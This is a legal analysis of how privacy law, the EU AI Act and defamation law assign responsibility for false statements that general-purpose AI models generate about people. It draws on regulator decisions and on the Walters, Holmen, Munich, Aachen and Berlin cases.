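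According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI has since added a web search that shows its sources, published assessments of how accurately its models describe people, and introduced new factuality tests for GPT-5. Because of these and other changes, the federal regulator declared the complaint "conditionally resolved". In one of the new tests, the model writes biographies of notable figures. Good results on that test would be weak evidence that the model is accurate about people whom the training text rarely mentions.

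The wording of the purpose test also affected the outcome. Quebec's law requires accuracy only when an organisation uses the information to make a decision about someone. Citing the law's specifics, Quebec's regulator made no finding on accuracy. The other three regulators found that OpenAI had broken their laws.

The Canadian approach lies between the British and European ones. It lets warnings count toward compliance, but only if the developer has measured the relevant kind of error and given users a way to check. A general-purpose developer can do both without knowing every use. However, the investigation excluded what OpenAI's business customers build with its models, so the regulators did not decide what OpenAI would owe the people in the utility's or the lender's files.

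### Is an invented statement personal data?

All of this assumes that the accuracy principle covers statements that a model makes up. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In *Nowak*, the Court of Justice read this definition broadly enough to include opinions and assessments, and held that information can relate to someone through its content, purpose or effect. The definition does not require the information to be true. If it did, nobody could use the right to rectify inaccurate data, because false data would not be personal data.

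A false sentence that gives a woman's full name and address therefore counts as personal data. It is harder to say whether a sentence with only a common name does. Suppose the studio's model writes a sentence about a fictional debtor called Anna Berg, and forty real women have that name. The sentence is not about any of them while it stays in a plot draft. If a clerk at the utility pastes it into a real Anna Berg's file, it relates to her through its effect, and the utility has to correct it. The model generated the same words in both cases, and its developer may have had no way to tell the cases apart.

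OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it acts on a correction request only if it can verify that the information relates to the person asking, which it often cannot do for someone with a common name. It also argued that Canadian privacy law exempts outputs that people create for personal or domestic purposes. The regulators replied that this exemption protects individuals, not a company that runs a commercial service.

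### Does the model itself contain the false statement?

Regulators disagree about whether the duty to correct inaccurate personal data can extend to the trained model. In a discussion paper of July 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model stores no personal data. Training breaks text into fragments and turns the relations between them into numbers, which in the commissioner's view carry no information about any individual. On this view, people can demand the correction of an AI system's inputs and outputs, but they have no rights over the model. The commissioner added that a developer's breach of the law during training does not make it unlawful for others to use the model.

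The EDPB took a different view in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It held that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that authorities must examine each one. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract the personal data of people in its training set, or obtain such data through ordinary questions, on purpose or by accident. The EDPB also expects a deployer to appropriately assess whether the developer trained the model lawfully.

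On Hamburg's view, the organisation that operates the system is responsible for the false sentence, so the utility is responsible for its complaint summaries and the developer for its own chatbot. Hamburg's view also implies that a developer that only publishes a model for download has no further duty once training ends. On the EDPB's view, a model that can reproduce someone's data still contains personal data after its release, so a developer that keeps a copy and a deployer that downloads one may both have duties concerning the model itself.

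But the EDPB's test concerns data that were in the training set, and many false statements were not. If someone wrote in a forum that the woman never pays her bills, and the model has memorised the post, then the falsehood is in the model and she could ask the developer to deal with it there. If the model made the claim up from general patterns, there may be no stored statement to extract, and the falsehood first exists when the system produces the answer. For inventions of that kind, even the EDPB's reasoning leads mainly to whoever controls the output. (The questions before the EDPB were about anonymity and the legal grounds for processing, and it did not set out to settle this one.)

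OpenAI gave the Canadian regulators an account similar to Hamburg's. It said its models do not store copies of their training text and that it cannot currently remove what a trained model has learned about a person. When it cannot correct an error, it blocks the information from appearing in ChatGPT's answers. It can also prompt ChatGPT to search the web for up-to-date information about the person and answer from that, which helps only if the web contains correct information about them.

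In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposed definition, information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person. A developer could cite this to argue that the numbers in its model are not personal data in its hands. The argument would be weaker for an output that contains a full name and a home town, which identify the person to anyone who reads it. The proposal also stated that developers may rely on their legitimate interests to train AI on personal data, subject to safeguards, but it did not change the wording of the accuracy principle.

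### The complaints and the Italian fine

Noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, has twice asked authorities to apply the accuracy principle to ChatGPT. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had replied that it could not correct the date and could only block it by blocking everything else about him. It has since told the Canadian regulators that it can block individual details about a public figure. According to Analytics Insight's *ChatGPT Under Fire*, the Austrian authority passed the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which had not addressed it when noyb made its second complaint.

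That complaint, noyb (2025), concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role. He asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false but included his real home town and the right number of sons. When he complained, OpenAI sent him a standard reply. Noyb argues OpenAI should have taken every reasonable step to keep such an answer accurate, and treats OpenAI's warning that output "may not always be accurate" as an admission that the model cannot comply. Noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, and suggested a fine.

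Noyb's demand for fine-tuning assumes that the duty applies to the model itself. It also raises a problem of proof. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that the outlet could not reproduce the story with ChatGPT or four other chatbots. Noyb had published a screenshot but not the full chat, so earlier messages may have influenced the answer. Noyb said that ChatGPT's memory function was off and that the answer had appeared in other accounts, but it shared no evidence of this. A failure to reproduce the answer does not show that ChatGPT never gave it. If the model produced it once in 1,000 attempts, someone who asked ten times would miss it 99% of the time. For the same reason, an authority could not confirm with a few questions that the fine-tuning had worked.

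Noyb deliberately filed its complaint in Norway. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a main establishment in one country deals mainly with that country's authority. Noyb argued that OpenAI's Dublin office, whose staff worked mostly in sales, made no real decisions about the model, so the Norwegian authority could act by itself. But by June 2025 the Irish commission was in charge of the case.

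The question of which authority may act also decided the Italian case. In March 2023 Italy's authority, the Garante, temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, partly because ChatGPT gave false information about people. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) recounts that it lifted the restriction in April 2023 on conditions that included giving people in Italy a tool to correct false data about them in ChatGPT's answers or, where correction was technically impossible, to have their data deleted. The Garante did not ask what anyone was using the answers for. OpenAI replied that it was still researching how to correct data, and offered a form and an email address in the meantime.

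In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for breaches concerning a data leak, the legal basis for training, transparency, age checks and failure to run an information campaign. None of the breaches concerned accuracy. In March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's court of first instance, annulled the whole decision. The judge held that the Garante should have handed over the pending case when Ireland became the lead authority in February 2024. She did not consider OpenAI's nine other grounds of appeal, including its arguments about the legal basis and transparency, so the judgment does not show whether ChatGPT complied with the GDPR.

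The Garante had kept the breaches it regarded as finished and sent only the continuing ones to Ireland. A critical analysis, *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubts that the Irish commission can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there, in which case no authority could. This gap should matter less for accuracy, because a developer whose chatbot still makes up statements about people is arguably still in breach. The Irish commission can therefore decide whether a developer must do more than warn its users, as requested in the Holmen complaint. In November 2026, twenty months after the filing, noyb still listed the complaint as pending.

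## How does the EU AI Act attach accuracy to a model with many purposes?

Data protection law can apply to a single false sentence about one person. The AI Act's accuracy requirement concerns how well a whole system performs, and it applies only to systems with certain uses. The use a provider intends for a system determines both whether the requirement applies and how accurate the system must be. A general-purpose model comes under the requirement only indirectly, once someone has built a system around it and has decided, or appears to have decided, what that system is for.

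### From intended purpose to a declared figure

Under Article 3(12) of the Act, a system's intended purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use", so "processing text" would be too vague for the lender's system. Its purpose would be something like drafting notes on applicants for consumer loans, from documents in the lender's files, for loan officers to read before they decide.

Under Article 6, a system's purpose determines whether it is high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside assessment under EU product laws. Others qualify because their use appears in Annex III, which lists about 25 uses in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and access to essential services. One listed use is evaluating people's creditworthiness, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives the example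 of credit scoring that denies someone a loan.

Article 8 ties all the requirements for a high-risk system to its intended purpose and the state of the art. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before release, against metrics and thresholds that it set in advance to suit the purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level and its metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known circumstances that could make the system less accurate.

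Suppose the lender measures the share of notes that contain no false statement about the applicant. It might set a threshold of 99.9%, run the system on old applications whose facts it has checked, and get a result of 99.92%. In its instructions to loan officers, the lender would give that figure, explain the method, and warn that the system makes more mistakes with, say, scanned foreign payslips.

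The Act sets no minimum accuracy figure. The provider chooses the metric and the level. For a system that assesses creditworthiness, the provider also carries out its own conformity assessment, which checks before release that the system meets the requirements. An authority that thought a level of 99.9% was too low would have to show that it was not appropriate to the system's purpose.

All of these articles apply to systems. No article requires a general-purpose model to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Lawmakers could not simply have applied Article 15 to models, because a model on its own has no intended purpose by which to judge what level is appropriate. Instead, they gave models a separate chapter, in which the main duty is to document the model.

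### What the developer of a model has to disclose

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026.

Article 53 requires the developer to prepare separate documentation for the authorities and for downstream developers. The version for the authorities must describe how the developer trained and tested the model and include the evaluation results. The developer provides it on request to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) or a national authority. Annex XI sets out the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, its usage policy, its architecture, its training data and the computation used to train it.

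Under Annex XI, developers of models with "systemic risk" must also describe their evaluation methods, metrics and results in detail. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations falls into this category. But the required evaluations concern large-scale dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, rather than accuracy on everyday questions, such as one about an electricity bill.

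Annex XII governs what downstream developers receive. It repeats many of the items in Annex XI and adds practical details, such as how to connect the model to other software and how much text it can take in at once. It does not mention evaluation results. A lender that builds on the model therefore has no express right to the developer's accuracy scores, although the AI Office can demand them.

The lender can still argue that the developer must share accuracy scores. Article 53 also requires the documentation to give downstream developers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and to enable them to comply with the Act. A lender subject to Article 15 could say that it cannot comply without knowing how often the model is wrong. The developer could reply that lawmakers would have listed accuracy scores in Annex XII if they had wanted developers to share them, and that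 Article 53 protects trade secrets. The lender's argument is stronger, at least for results that already exist, because Annex XII is only a minimum.

The lender is in a much weaker position if the developer never ran the relevant test. Article 53 does not require a developer to measure accuracy on any particular subject. OpenAI, for example, had not tested what its older models say about individuals. A developer in that position could hand over all the information it had, and the lender would still know nothing about the errors that matter to it.

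Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with Article 53. The Code includes a documentation form that marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream developers. The form has entries for intended and restricted uses but none for accuracy scores. Signatories also promise to give downstream developers further information on request, normally within 14 days, if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act. The lender could use this commitment to ask for hallucination rates by subject.

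Developers of free and open-source models do not have to produce either set of documentation unless the models pose systemic risk. A lender that downloads a small open model may therefore have to rely on whatever the developer chose to publish.

### When a firm that repurposes a system becomes its provider

Under Article 25, a firm other than the original provider takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or makes another system high-risk by changing its intended purpose. The rule on changes of purpose expressly covers general-purpose AI systems, such as a chatbot that people can use for many tasks.

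A lender could therefore become a provider without writing any software. If a chatbot's developer has ruled out credit assessment, but a lender tells its staff to assess applicants with the chatbot anyway, the lender has changed the chatbot's purpose. The lender must then achieve, test and declare an appropriate level of accuracy for a chatbot it didn't build. The developer is no longer the provider of that specific system.

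*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, sets out what help the original provider owes in such a case. Where relevant, the original provider must supply technical documentation, tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes", and give it targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. These are the right requirements for accuracy, because the lender could learn where the chatbot tends to go wrong and run its own credit files through it.

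But the original provider has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The older version of the article already let such a provider withhold its documentation, and the new wording also expressly releases it from the duty to cooperate. In the example, the exclusion that made the lender the provider also frees the chatbot company from having to help it under this rule.

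Article 25(4) separately requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies something used in it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The amendment added AI models to the list of things supplied, so the rule now clearly covers developers of general-purpose models. Unlike the duty to help a firm that repurposes a system, this rule has no exception for suppliers that prohibit high-risk uses. It also does not exempt developers that publish a general-purpose model under an open-source licence, although it is unclear how they could reach a written agreement with everyone who downloads it. Perhaps the licence itself would have to serve as the agreement.

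The amendment also introduced fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching either duty. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly gave Brussels more time. That is a fair description of the new deadlines, but less so of Article 25, because a model's developer now has a financial reason to answer a lender's questions about errors, even if the Act does not specify what the answers must contain.

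A lender might train an openly available model further on its own past credit notes. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the lender becomes the provider of a new model only if this further training uses more than one third of the computation that went into the original.

Few firms will come near that threshold. Training computation is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text, so for the same model one can compare the amounts of text alone. If the developer used 15 trillion word fragments, the threshold is a third of that, or 5 trillion. A lender with 100,000 old notes of 1,000 fragments each has 100 million, which is 1/50,000 of the threshold.

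Even that much retraining could noticeably raise or lower the model's accuracy on credit notes. The lender is responsible for the result as the system's provider. But nobody has to draw up model documentation for the retrained version, and the original developer's test scores may no longer apply to it.

### Systems presented as suitable for everything

So far the original provider's intention has been clear, but many companies sell businesses a general assistant without recommending credit assessment or ruling it out. If silence meant that the company did not intend that use, it would never have to make the assistant accurate for credit assessment, and every lender that bought it for that use would become a provider.

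In May 2026, the European Commission proposed a different answer in paragraph 12 of its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The paragraph covers systems that providers present as broadly applicable across many contexts. If the provider's materials do not consistently limit the system's application or exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose "will be deemed to ...", and the system is high-risk. This applies particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

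A provider cannot exclude a use through its terms of service alone if its examples or marketing promote that use. For example, if an assistant's terms prohibit credit decisions but its website features a bank that "screens applicants in seconds" with it, then on the Commission's reading the assistant is intended for credit assessment. To exclude that use, the provider would have to remove the case study and state the limit clearly and coherently in all its materials.

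Under the draft guidelines, providers decide whether their AI systems are high-risk, subject to the authorities' supervision. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons said this "significantly raises the stakes for providers", because the decision can affect other companies along the value chain. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) concludes that the Commission intends to apply the high-risk rules broadly, based on the draft's more than 130 pages of examples.

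Providers of general-purpose systems can reasonably complain that paragraph 12 creates a presumption against them. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, as specified in its materials. A company whose materials don't mention credit has not obviously specified credit assessment. The Act also has a separate term, reasonably foreseeable misuse, for uses that a provider should expect but does not intend. The draft places such misuse outside the intended purpose, but two paragraphs later it treats foreseeability as a sign of what the provider intended.

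The 2026 amendments strengthen this objection. They ban AI systems intended to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and also systems for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", unless the provider has adequate safeguards. Lawmakers therefore know how to regulate a general-purpose system by what it can foreseeably do, but they did not do so for credit assessment.

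The draft can be reconciled with the Act's definitions. A foreseeable use is misuse if the provider consistently rules it out, but not if the provider leaves it open. A customer who reads that an assistant can handle "any business task" may reasonably take that to include credit notes. Foreseeability then matters only when the provider's materials leave the question open. Article 75 of the Act also gives the Commission some support, since it provides for checks on general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. Such checks would make little sense if a general-purpose system could never be high-risk as sold.

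A company that sells a specialised credit tool has to test it and declare its accuracy. The stronger argument for paragraph 12 is that, without it, a competitor could offer the same function in a general-purpose assistant and have neither duty, simply because its brochure was vaguer. The competitor writes that brochure, so it can avoid the presumption by being specific.

However, testing for every deemed purpose is hardly realistic. Testing the lender's credit notes would take a sample of about 2,250 checked outputs. If a text assistant suited 20 of the uses in Annex III and each needed a sample that size, its provider would have to check 45,000 outputs for every version it released. The provider would also need representative files from schools, employers, courts and immigration offices.

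Most providers would probably exclude the high-risk uses instead. Excluding them would give lenders clearer notice, but it would not make any assistant more accurate, and the provider would no longer have to help firms that repurpose the system.

The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. The draft could still have considerable influence, because the Commission would often be applying its own interpretation. Since the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office has had exclusive power, with some exceptions, to supervise systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, including the best-known chatbots.

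The Commission released the draft after missing a February deadline (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The consultation closed on 23 July, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Issue 6 Draft High Risk Guidelines* (2026) expected the final version by the end of the year. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a final version of these guidelines or of its separate guidelines on Article 25, which are supposed to explain when a change of purpose makes a firm a provider. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists both among the texts the Commission planned for 2026, along with guidelines on the high-risk requirements, which would include accuracy.

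### Fixed dates and missing standards

The European Union's amending regulation postpones the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Commission may also limit the accuracy requirement and other requirements for certain products if the relevant product law gives equivalent protection. It has until August 2027 to specify which ones.

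The lack of technical standards was one reason for the delay. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows one, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. For Article 15, a standard could specify how to choose a metric, how large a test should be and how to report the result. A lender that followed it would no longer have to defend each choice from scratch.

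When the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, it defined accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, and treated statistical accuracy as only one way of measuring that. The definition suits a credit tool, but it gives little guidance for a model designed to do almost anything.

The European Parliament's timeline records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published the first harmonised standard, which covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to organise its work. The other standards, including the one on accuracy and robustness, were still in development. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models and instead pointed developers to the Code of Practice, which does not give those who follow it a presumption of conformity.

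The Commission originally wanted the start date of the high-risk rules to depend on whether standards and guidance were available. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Article 15 will therefore apply to credit assessment in December 2027 even if no accuracy standard exists by then. A fixed date leaves standards bodies less room for delay, but if they are late again, each lender will have to decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means, and its supervisor may disagree.

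The amendments also contain a large exception for older systems. A provider that puts a high-risk system into service before the rules apply does not have to comply unless it later changes the system's design significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) A lender that starts using its system in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 15 for some time. How long is uncertain, because developers regularly retire models, forcing lenders to switch to new ones. Replacing the model that writes the notes looks like a significant change, though the Act does not settle the point.

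### The lender's credit notes

Suppose the lender starts in 2028. Its duties depend on how it obtained the system:

| How the lender obtains the system | Provider of the high-risk system | Help the provider can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Builds it on a developer's model | The lender | Model documentation, and a written agreement on information and technical access |
| Buys a tool made for credit notes | The maker of the tool | The same, if it uses another company's model |
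| Uses a chatbot whose provider consistently excludes credit assessment | The lender | None for repurposing the chatbot, and a doubtful claim to a written agreement |
| Uses a chatbot sold for any business task, with no exclusions | The chatbot's provider, if the Commission's draft is right | Usually none needed, because it developed the model itself |

In the last two cases, the lender's staff may type the same request into the same kind of chatbot and get the same false sentence about unpaid electricity bills. Which company is responsible for the system's accuracy depends on what the chatbot's provider wrote in its marketing and terms. A lender that wants to avoid becoming a provider should read those documents before signing. A lender that is not the provider still has duties as a deployer.

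Article 6(3) exempts systems on the Annex III list from high-risk status if they do not materially influence decisions, for example because they only prepare material for a human assessment. A system that only sorted payslips by date could qualify. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and profiling includes the automated evaluation of someone's economic situation or reliability. The lender might argue that its system only prepares a note for a loan officer to read before deciding, but a system that describes an applicant as a poor payer almost certainly could not qualify.

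Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect, while others fear it will be too wide. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, the digital rights organisation CDT Europe objected that some of the Commission's examples wrongly suggest that human oversight can take a system out of the high-risk category. CDT Europe pointed to automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output even when the final decision is formally theirs.

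If the lender is the provider, it has to decide how accurate the notes must be. On the invented figures used earlier, its break-even error rate is 4% if it counts only its own losses and about 0.13% if it also counts the applicant's. The Act gives no formula for choosing between these rates, but Article 9 requires the provider to consider risks to people's fundamental rights, so the lender cannot consider only its own losses. However, the extra interest an applicant pays elsewhere may not count as harm to a fundamental right unless the errors also fall more heavily on, say, one ethnic group.

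The lender then declares its figure in instructions that its own loan officers will read. Article 15 does not require it to give the figure to applicants. If the lender honestly declares an error rate of 4%, it has met the duty to declare, and any dispute would be about whether 4% is appropriate. For a system that the lender provides itself, the national financial supervisor will usually decide that, not the AI Office. Without a standard, the supervisor would have no agreed number to cite.

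The studio and the utility do not have to make this decision, because Article 15 does not apply to them, however often their systems are wrong. Plot ideas and summaries of customer complaints are not on the Annex III list, and the Act does not impose a lighter accuracy duty on systems below the high-risk level. If the utility recorded the false sentence about the bills in the woman's file, it could breach the GDPR without breaching Article 15.

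Even at the lender, the false sentence would not by itself breach Article 15. The woman cannot use that article to have the sentence corrected and has to rely on her right to rectification under the GDPR.

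## Which rules judge a false answer without asking what the model is for?

Some laws can apply to a false answer even if nobody knows what the model is for. Defamation depends on the statement and the damage it does to someone's reputation. China's rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public, and consumer protection law applies to what a seller has claimed about its product. A developer that cannot list its model's uses can still break any of these rules. How far warnings and terms of use protect the developer depends on the rule and, for defamation, on the country.

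### A Georgia court sides with OpenAI

In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT answered that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the foundation. The real complaint did not accuse Walters of anything. He sued OpenAI in a Georgia state court. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) reports that this appears to have been the first lawsuit to allege that a chatbot produced defamatory content.

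Brown and Hummel's *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit* (2024) reports that Judge Tracie Cason let the case go ahead in January 2024. In May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, she ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains her three grounds, each of which would have been enough on its own.

One ground for the ruling was that the answer had no defamatory meaning. In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if someone could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. The judge applied this test to "a reasonable reader in Riehl's position", and Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, recounts that he sat on the foundation's board, knew that chatbots make things up, and had seen OpenAI's disclaimers. He also knew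 that his version of ChatGPT had a cutoff date earlier than the lawsuit. Within 90 minutes he had established that the accusation was false. According to the judge's order, quoted in MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025), ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it could be wrong.

Another ground was fault. American defamation law requires a private person to show at least that the publisher was negligent. A public figure must show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a system it knew would make errors. The judge replied that this standard would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful the company had been. She cited its work on reducing errors and its warnings to users as evidence of care.

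Walters also could not recover damages. He accepted that the answer had not harmed him, and he had not asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a plaintiff can claim punitive damages.

The warnings therefore helped OpenAI in two ways, by making it less reasonable to read the answer as fact and by showing that the company had taken care. Gibson Dunn, which represented OpenAI, gives them a central place in its account of the victory. But they worked so well partly because the reader had the complaint to compare the answer with. Suppose that a loan officer asks a chatbot about an applicant and it answers that she stopped paying her electricity bills in 2023. The officer has nothing to check this against, believes it, and turns her down. She would have a real loss, and a court might well find that a reasonable loan officer would take the sentence as fact, but she would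 still have to prove that the developer was at fault. The Georgia decision comes from a trial court, so it does not bind other judges who face such a case.

Some other American plaintiffs had better facts than Walters. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over a claim in an AI Overview, the summary Google places above its search results, that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River. The company says customers cancelled contracts as a result, which would be the kind of loss Walters lacked. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over a chatbot's claim that he had taken part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled in August 2025, and two months later Starbuck brought a similar suit against Google. At the end of 2025, no court had ruled on whether Google was liable in either suit.

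In another case, Microsoft's Bing merged the biography of Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator in Maryland, with that of a convicted terrorist named Jeffrey Battle. The educator sued, but in October 2024 a federal court sent the dispute to private arbitration because he was a Microsoft customer and had accepted an arbitration clause in its terms of use. The clause applied only because he happened to be a customer, and someone who has never used a chatbot has not agreed to its terms.

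### A Munich court holds Google to its own words

German courts have been much harder on the companies that run AI products. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam) for searches about a Munich publishing house. People who ran that search saw an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious business practices, lured customers into subscription traps and often changed its name to avoid being traced. It also linked the publisher to unrelated companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

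The publisher and a subsidiary asked for an interim injunction, and LG München I (2026), a Munich regional court, granted most of it on 28 May. Google must not repeat the forbidden statements in its AI Overviews and risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Vetrugno (2026) observes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the court applied an unusual theory of liability to an ordinary falsehood.

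German law allows anyone whose rights are infringed to demand that the "Störer", the person who caused the interference, stop it. The claimant does not have to prove fault, although she would have to for damages. But since a 2018 decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, a search engine that merely lists other people's pages has had to act only after it receives specific notice of an obvious infringement. Google argued that its AI Overviews should be treated the same way, because they too show information from other people's websites.

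The Munich court disagreed and treated the overview as Google's own statement, for which Google is directly responsible. The court reasoned that the overview answered the question in its own words, arranged the material under its own headings, gave advice, and contained claims found in none of the linked pages. It also noted that Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and that only Google could influence its algorithms.

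The court also considered why search engines enjoy special protection. People could not find anything on the internet without them, and search engines cannot investigate every page they list. In the court's view, neither reason applied here, because people can search without an AI summary, and Google can check a summary against its source pages without contacting the people who wrote them.

The judges never asked why anyone would search for the publisher. The publisher would have had the same claim whether the person reading the false statement was a customer with a suspicious invoice or a novelist looking for a plot. The developer's argument that it cannot foresee the use is therefore irrelevant here.

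The court also rejected Google's argument that users know they cannot trust AI blindly and can check the links. It held that a speaker generally remains liable for a statement even if readers could disprove it with further research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page. The overview made sense by itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no particular reason to check. The court added that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to treat them as unreliable and open every link.

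That last remark suggests that a warning such as "AI can make mistakes" would not have protected Google, although the court did not need to decide this because the overview had none. The Georgia case differs largely because Judge Cason asked what a reader with Riehl's knowledge would have believed, while the Munich judges asked what the text would convey to ordinary users. A warning can change what one careful journalist believes, but it gives a publisher much less protection when thousands of people read the text in a hurry.

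The court thought that Google's duty to check a particular statement might begin only when someone complains about it, but it left the point open. This made no difference to the outcome, because the publisher had complained by email and again through Google's online form, and Google had not compared the overview with its sources. The court refused to limit the duty to obvious infringements, which is the limit the law sets for ordinary search results. Under that limit, the publisher would have had nobody to sue over a less obvious falsehood, since the statement did not appear on the linked pages.

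The court also held that Google had to prove the truth of claims that damaged the publisher's reputation, and that comments from anonymous customers on review sites were not enough. The publisher had objected, too, to a statement that it worked with a certain debt collection company. That part of the application failed because the court found the claim too harmless to shift the burden of proof, and the publisher had not shown it to be untrue. The law of reputation therefore does not impose a general duty of accuracy, since it largely excludes wrong statements that make nobody look bad.

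The false text had disappeared from Google's overviews before the hearing. The court granted the injunction anyway, because Google had not formally promised to keep the text from reappearing and its algorithms might produce it again. This gives claimants a way around one difficulty in noyb's complaint about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, where a news outlet could not reproduce the false murder story about him. The Munich court accepted saved copies of the overviews, and the emails they were attached to, as sufficient evidence.

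Google said it would appeal. ASIS International quotes a spokesperson who called the decision "not yet final" and said that the "overwhelming majority" of AI Overviews provide accurate information. This may well be true, but it does not answer the publisher, whose complaint was about two particular overviews. (Munich's reasoning applies to companies as well as people, whereas the GDPR would not have helped the publisher, because it protects only natural persons.)

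### The doctor in Aachen and the perfumes in Berlin

In September 2026 a second regional court, in Aachen, followed the Munich court in a case about Google's AI Mode, which writes longer answers to search queries. *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026) describes AI Mode's answer about a doctor who had been a head of department at a university hospital until that summer. The answer stated that he had harassed his secretary on a business trip, lost his job, received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion and then collected a six-figure settlement. The system had apparently attached his name to reports about another former senior employee of the same hospital. The newspaper articles it linked to did not name him.

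The doctor wrote to Google on the day a colleague alerted him, and Google told him it would take no action. A lawyer's letter achieved nothing either. According to *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), the court held Google responsible as a Störer because it provides the AI search, knew the facts and had actively refused to act. The judges thought that checking would have been easy. They wrote that if Google had put the doctor's objections to its own AI, it would have discovered that the statements were false.

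The court cannot have known how the AI would have replied, and a system that generates a false conviction might also generate arguments for it. Still, comparing the answer with the linked articles would have shown that none of them named the doctor. The order came less than four weeks after the doctor first learned of the problem. Holmen's complaint under the GDPR was still pending in November.

Pfitzer also points to a comparable German decision about Grok, the chatbot on the platform X, so the approach extends beyond search engines. Outside Germany, too, companies can be held to what their AI products tell people. A Canadian tribunal had already made Air Canada honour a refund policy that its chatbot had invented, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

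A Berlin court took a different view of AI summaries four days after the Munich ruling. The applicant in LG Berlin II (2026), part of a perfume group, argued that Google was using its trademarks in AI answers that named its perfumes and pointed users to cheaper imitations. The court rejected the claim. According to SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the court reasoned that users see such answers as presenting information from other websites and know that Google does not sell perfume. Every statement in the overview linked to a search result that supported it.

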